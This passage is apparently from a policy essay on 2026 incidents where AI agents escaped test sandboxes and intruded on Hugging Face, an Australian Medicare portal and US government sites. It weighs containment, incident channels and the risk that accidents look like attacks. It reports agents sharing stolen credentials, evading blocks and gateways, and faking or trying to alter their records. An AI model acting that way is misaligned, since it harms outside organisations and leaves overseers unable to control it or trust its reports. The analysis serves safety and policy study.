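The events were not tightly coupled, though. OpenAI had weeks to act on the first signs and several days to stop the final attack. Irregular's tests would have been safer if someone had checked whether the machines were online. Better management could probably have prevented most of these accidents, so they were less inevitable than Perrow's theory predicts.

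Sagan's findings fit what happened more closely. An OpenAI team saw the danger in May, but the people handling the outage in July didn't know how significant it was. When Gemini stopped, Google took this as evidence that its safeguards worked, although the model had already entered three companies' systems. Even the outside investigators felt pressure to be tactful. METR acknowledges that it worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders, and that this influenced its judgement during drafting and editing, though it stands by its conclusions.

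The companies have nevertheless been more open in some ways than the armed forces Sagan studied. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood about 1,300 agent transcripts, including the models' reasoning, and Anthropic searched for its own incidents and published them within a week.

The unilateralist's curse applies better to OpenAI's agents than to the developers, because no developer knowingly ran a test that the others had judged too dangerous. Some agents refused to take part, and one described the attack as "clearly unethical", but their refusal couldn't stop the rest. If one agent found a set of credentials and shared it, hundreds of others could use it.

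The agents' behaviour also shows a weakness in the usual remedy of deferring to the group. One agent hesitated because it had no permission to interfere with real systems, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO". Deferring to the group helps only when the group's judgement is better than one's own. Rival developers would have the same problem if they all copied each other's optimistic safety assessments.

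### Why the damage stayed limited

None of these accidents is known to have caused deaths or widespread disruption, though they affected more organisations than the first reports suggested. By 26 September, OpenAI had notified over 100 organisations, including some government bodies, that its models might have affected them. Tom's Guide reports that the affected sites included public wikis that agents had used as message boards.

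The damage was limited partly because the models were pursuing narrow goals. Anthropic saw no sign that Claude had aims of its own in the incidents it reviewed, and OpenAI's agents were focused on passing their test. OpenAI's agents also had limited time. METR found that the attack on Hugging Face wound down on 12 July as many agents' runs ended, before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible.

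Other organisations' defences also helped. Hugging Face stopped its intruders, and the public registry automatically removed the package that Mythos 5 had published there. The developers could stop the tests because they controlled the computers the models ran on. OpenAI later deactivated and encrypted the model most responsible for the Hugging Face attack.

Mythos 5's package ran on every system that installed it, and it was probably partly luck that only 15 did. With a more popular package name, it could have reached many more. The model didn't know in advance that the security company existed.

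### The case for many separate developers

When several developers work separately, a failure at one can stay contained if the others don't share its cause. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay in favour of decentralised AI, warns that concentrating capability creates a single point of failure. It also argues that many organisations and users testing different systems will find more faults than one developer would.

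Suppose six developers each serve a sixth of all users, and an accident harms only the users of the developer that causes it. Accidents are about six times as frequent as with one developer, but each is a sixth as large. The average yearly harm is the same, but a year in which everyone is harmed is much less likely. Frequent small accidents also give people more chances to learn. If the first one led all six developers to halve their risk, the yearly chance of an accident would fall from 26 to 14 per cent.

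Some developers learned from a rival's accident in 2026. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed its accident, found incidents of its own and contacted Irregular, which then warned other developers. Without the accident at OpenAI, the faulty tests might have continued for months, and a sole developer would have had no rival's mistake to learn from.

The assumption about users does not fit these accidents, however. The harm to Hugging Face and to the companies that Claude entered did not depend on how many customers OpenAI or Anthropic had. If an accident at a small developer can harm outsiders as much as one at a large developer, six developers cause about six times as much total harm as one.

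### What could remove the limits

More capable models could make containment harder. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that developers can no longer guarantee that their agents won't escape a test environment, and that researchers doubt better security alone will solve the problem. Irregular thinks existing safeguards could have prevented most of its incidents but may not be enough for stronger models. OpenAI's containment failed again in September, after the company tightened its controls.

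It may also become harder to learn from accidents. METR found that about 7 per cent of the transcripts it studied contained false records of what the agents had done. The agents were only testing the technique, and the fakes were easy to spot. The agents also tried to alter past records, but failed in the transcripts METR saw. The investigators had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents they considered unreliable. If future agents could falsify records convincingly, a developer might not know that an accident had happened, let alone what caused it. One of the investigators suggests in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that this incident could be the last major warning anyone gets.

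Better investigations could preserve some of the benefit. METR wants outside researchers to be able to run the models involved, read full transcripts, interview staff and search training data for similar behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Close competitors have commercial reasons to resist such access, because their training data and methods are among the secrets that give them an advantage.

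Shared infrastructure helps accidents spread. Suppose each organisation that an accident reaches leads on average to *R* others, through stolen credentials, software packages or common suppliers. As long as *R* is below 1, an accident that begins at one organisation will reach an average of

1 / (1 − *R*)

organisations in total. That is two if *R* is 0.5 and ten if *R* is 0.9. At 1 or above, it could continue until defenders stopped it or it ran out of vulnerable targets. Nobody has measured *R* for AI accidents. The 2026 incidents died out, which suggests it was below 1, but a moderate increase in models' ability to use what they steal could have a disproportionate effect.

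A developer is less able to switch off a failing model once others have copied it. OpenAI expects that other models, including open-weight ones, will soon match the abilities of those that attacked Hugging Face. If thousands of people run copies of the same open-weight model, a flaw in its training can cause failures in all the copies, and no single company can stop them. Developers that distil each other's models could also copy some of their faults, so models from six different companies may fail in more similar ways than expected.

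## When an accident looks like an attack

States find it easier to hold back when each can see that the other is doing so, and accidents make this harder to see. An AI agent that gets out of a test in California and enters a ministry's server abroad leaves much the same traces as a foreign intelligence service, so the ministry cannot tell at first that nobody ordered the intrusion. If developers keep having accidents, governments will repeatedly have to decide whether a rival has attacked them. Carelessness at a company could then upset stability, the condition in which neither state gains by attacking.

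### From detection to response

The victim first has to notice the intrusion, and in 2026 many victims didn't. The developer may also miss it, or notice it and misjudge it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to agents using their message board to move through its network. The staff on call let the test continue. Late detection makes an accident look worse, because a victim that discovers an old intrusion will wonder why nobody reported it.

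Next, the victim has to work out whose agent it was. Outsiders have sometimes relied on circumstantial clues. Fortune (2026) reports that agents stopped posting on a German wiki soon after visitors with links to OpenAI had looked at the site, and researchers took this as a sign that the company had shut them down. That is thin evidence for retaliation. Even correctly tracing an agent identifies only the company, so a Chinese ministry that traced one to OpenAI would still have to decide whether the American government was behind the agent's actions.

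Intent is harder to judge in incidents caused by AI agents than in most malfunctions. A faulty server sends out nonsense, which an engineer can recognize as a fault. Persistence used to be a fair sign that a person was in charge, but an AI agent looking for a statistic may search for passwords, move to a second target when it can't get into the first, and find a way around a block, as a spy would.

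The government then has to choose a response, often before the investigation is complete. Let *q* be the probability that the intrusion was deliberate, *A* the loss from leaving a real attack unanswered and *M* the loss from retaliating for an accident. Retaliation makes sense if *q* × *A* is greater than (1 − *q*) × *M*, which means

*q* > *M* / (*A* + *M*).

Suppose *A* is 10. If a mistaken military strike would do 90 units of harm, the government should be at least 90 per cent sure before ordering one. It needs to be only 20 per cent sure before ordering a cyberattack that would do 2.5 units of harm if mistaken.

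### How threats of sabotage add to suspicion

Large training runs often fail because of faulty chips or software bugs. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a rival's standing threat of sabotage would give a developer reason to suspect an attack whenever a run failed. An unexplained agent in the developer's network could also look like the first step of a sabotage campaign.

Suppose that one in ten intrusions by a rival's AI agents is deliberate. Investigators find that the latest agent withdrew by itself, which is twice as likely in an accident as in an attack. The probability of an attack is then about 5 per cent, too low to justify any retaliation in the example above. Now suppose the rival has threatened sabotage, so the government initially considers an attack and an accident equally likely. With the same evidence, the probability of an attack is 33 per cent, which is high enough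 to justify the cyberattack but still not a military strike.

Saboteurs can also claim that an attack was an accident. A state could send an AI agent into a rival's data centre and, if somebody caught it, blame a test that had gone wrong. Sabotage would become less risky if victims usually believed such stories, but if they never did, a developer with a real accident would have less reason to report it.

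### The Medicare portal

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs one case from emails and text messages tabled in Australia's parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from a national health institute, it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, by making the server follow its instructions without a password. It read parts of internal files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

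| Event | Date in 2026 | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI has recorded the incident internally | By 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 10 September | 83 |
| Services Australia's staff see the email | 11 September | 84 |
| They confirm the weakness in the portal | 15 September | 88 |
| The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 19 September | 92 |

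OpenAI had emailed a public tip-off inbox that staff checked once a day. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, later agreed that Australia might not have discovered the breach without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He said the company had wanted to understand the facts first. In KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he adds that OpenAI staff had thought of it as a technical matter and looked for technical counterparts.

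The Australian government was angry, but it treated the breach as misconduct by a company from a friendly country, never as an American operation. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained directly to Sam Altman, set up a taskforce and asked whether to refer the matter to the police. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that his deputy called the impact "relatively minor".

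Suppose the portal had been Chinese, and China's investigators had found the intrusion themselves in July. They would have seen an American agent try one health agency, move on to another, get around its defences and test whether it could write files there. An intelligence service preparing a larger operation might do the same. If Beijing had demanded an explanation, American officials could have truthfully denied knowing about the intrusion, since OpenAI itself doesn't seem to have found it before August. An email from the company in September would then have made the denial look like a lie, and the four weeks between OpenAI's internal record and that email would have looked like time spent on a cover story.

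Even then, China would probably have repaired the portal and protested. The portal held mostly aggregate statistics, and the two countries routinely spy on each other without going to war. The same behaviour would be much harder to excuse in the network of a power grid or an AI laboratory.

### Probes of American government sites

On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also behaved unexpectedly on US federal websites over the summer. The Los Angeles Times article *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) reports that agents took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and posted it elsewhere online without being asked. Agents also found developer keys, a kind of password for software, and used them to collect public data. The newspaper links these keys to the Department of Education, whereas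 the Bulgarian report *OpenAI спря обучението на нови модели след серия от инциденти* describes agents using publicly available credentials at the Census Bureau.

Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found signs that agents that appeared to be OpenAI's had tried and failed to break into a US Education Department website. OpenAI has not confirmed this. The Insider's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI атаковали сайт Минобразования США* reports that Transluce also found uncontrolled activity on sites of the Justice and Commerce Departments and five state governments, but could not firmly link all of it to OpenAI.

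In this case, the developer and the victims were in the same country and the company was reviewing its own records, yet the source of some of the activity was still unknown. If a Chinese developer's agents had left the same traces, American officials would have seen intrusions at four federal bodies and five state governments in one summer. The reposted SEC material might have looked like a delivery to an accomplice. Officials would probably have blamed China for the unexplained activity too.

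The Chinese company could have offered its agents' transcripts to show that nobody had ordered any of this. But American agencies already think Beijing likely knew about Chinese companies' distillation campaigns, so they might well suspect Beijing of editing the transcripts. The agents' small gain would be better evidence of innocence, because a spy would have had no reason to steal something anyone could download.

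### Whether accidents start wars

There are good reasons to doubt that any of this would lead to war. In *The Causes of War* (1973), the historian Geoffrey Blainey examined international wars since 1700 and argued that the supposedly accidental ones began with deliberate decisions. The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg took a similar view in *Wars Are Not Accidents* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2024). Leaders who don't want a war can usually treat an incident as an accident, even if they privately suspect an attack.

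In 1999 American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The United States blamed outdated maps, but China rejected this explanation. Crowds attacked American diplomatic buildings in China, but the Chinese armed forces did not retaliate. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan. Both countries have nuclear weapons. Pakistan protested but did not fire back. China and Pakistan could each see that war would be worse, even without believing that the incident was an accident.

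Under Blainey's argument, a war can be deliberate and still be based on a mistake. Karl Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, stresses that leaders' beliefs about AI can matter more than the truth. A government that attacked because it mistook a runaway agent for the start of an offensive would be choosing war in Blainey's sense, but it might not have done so without the accident.

The argument also barely covers responses short of war. In the example above, a government that was only a third convinced still had reason to order a cyberattack. The attack could damage an innocent developer, spread further than intended, or provoke a response from a rival that believed it had done nothing wrong.

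AI agents can make mistakes every week, whereas embassy bombings and stray missiles are rare. If each serious AI accident between rivals had an independent 1 per cent chance of leading to an armed clash, 100 such accidents would carry a 63 per cent chance of at least one clash. None of the cases disclosed so far has led to a clash between states.

### The US–China incident channel

American and Chinese officials have discussed an emergency line for AI since 2023. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) describes talks in Switzerland in 2024, at which the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned to export controls. Later that year, the two governments agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. In May 2026, shared alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model revived the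 idea of an emergency line.

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed at their September summit to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The White House promised a channel for "SI incidents" (SI is short for super intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI), while the Chinese version refers to "AI incidents". The difference may be only in wording. More importantly, the Greek technology site InfoCom pointed out that the White House announcement did not settle when the channel would open, which incidents would justify using it or what each side would reveal.

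In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US-China AI dialogue was established but the alert channel was still being built, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) still called the channel "proposed" on 12 November. As of early December, there was a public commitment to the channel but no report of its use.

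The incident channel's usefulness will depend on its threshold for notification. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests that governments would notify each other when an autonomous agent gained unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An intrusion like the one at Medicare would meet Triolo's threshold but not Chan's. A low threshold could produce more messages than officials can assess, while a high one would leave victims to discover and interpret most small intrusions alone.

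Triolo adds that each country would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The United States has so far relied largely on voluntary measures. SecurityWeek (2026) reports that three federal agencies have issued ten voluntary practices for handling and reporting incidents with rogue agents.

An article in *The National Interest*, as summarised by Al Bayan, proposes that Washington and Beijing agree on definitions of "loss of control" and "AI-enabled attack". It also proposes that military officers and technical experts join diplomats on the line between the two governments. Some Chinese experts want similar measures. A Fudan University researcher writing in Global Times supports incident reporting and emergency channels, but warns that Washington could use the language of arms control to lock in its technological lead.

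### Prompt disclosure and traceable agents

OpenAI now reports intrusions faster. According to KBC, the company alerted New South Wales to another intrusion within 48 hours. Kwon told the Australian inquiry in October that OpenAI now monitors its models in real time during tests. He also said it would notify victims even before it fully understood what had happened. Early warning matters most between rivals, because a developer that says an intrusion was an accident is much easier to believe if it reports the intrusion before the victim finds it.

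Competition works against such openness. University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) notes that disclosure makes everyone safer, but the company that discloses bears the burden and may show attackers where to look. Searching for old incidents is also expensive. According to Information Age, OpenAI was spending over $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of records. A developer that didn't look would save the money and appear to have a better safety record. Compulsory reporting would reduce this advantage, and both OpenAI and Anthropic told the inquiry they would welcome it in Australia.

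Developers could also make their agents traceable. They might route all of an agent's traffic through a gateway that attaches a digital signature with the developer's name and an emergency contact. A website owner who noticed something odd could then call the right company within minutes.

But the agents most likely to cause trouble are those that have bypassed the gateway, as OpenAI's did when they escaped their sandboxes. A missing signature would therefore prove nothing, as with the proposed marks for military AI, and a valid one would show whose agent it was but not whether somebody had ordered the intrusion.

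Developers could partly fill that gap by publishing a short digital fingerprint of each day's logs. After an accident, they could release the relevant transcript and let outsiders check that nobody had altered it since the fingerprint was published. This would not prove that the original log was complete or accurate.

### What a hotline cannot fix

During the Cuban missile crisis, the American government took nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one of the Soviet leader's most important messages. The two governments set up a direct teletype link the next year. It proved useful in the Middle East war of June 1967, when Israeli forces attacked the American intelligence ship *Liberty*, which Israel said they had mistaken for an Egyptian vessel. President Johnson used the link to tell Moscow that American aircraft heading towards the ship were only going to help it. In 1971 the two countries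 also agreed to notify each other at once of any accidental or unexplained nuclear incident that could lead to war.

Washington could explain those aircraft because it had sent them. Private companies run most frontier AI agents, so a government may learn of an accident later than the victim does. A hotline would not have provided a useful warning about the Medicare portal in June or July, because OpenAI doesn't seem to have known about the breach. A confident denial from an official over the hotline could also damage trust in the next message.

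The other side may not believe a hotline message that calls the incident an accident, because a state that had just carried out an attack would say the same thing. The message becomes more convincing if the sender also makes a sacrifice or does something easy to check, such as shutting down the agents, handing over their records or paying for the damage.

A hotline also works only if one side calls and the other answers. Pakistan complained in 2022 that India had not promptly told it about the missile, although the two countries had hotlines. India did not acknowledge the accident until two days later. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon reported that China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart. A line between Washington and Beijing would also leave out countries such as Australia, which have few frontier developers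 but many servers that an agent could enter.
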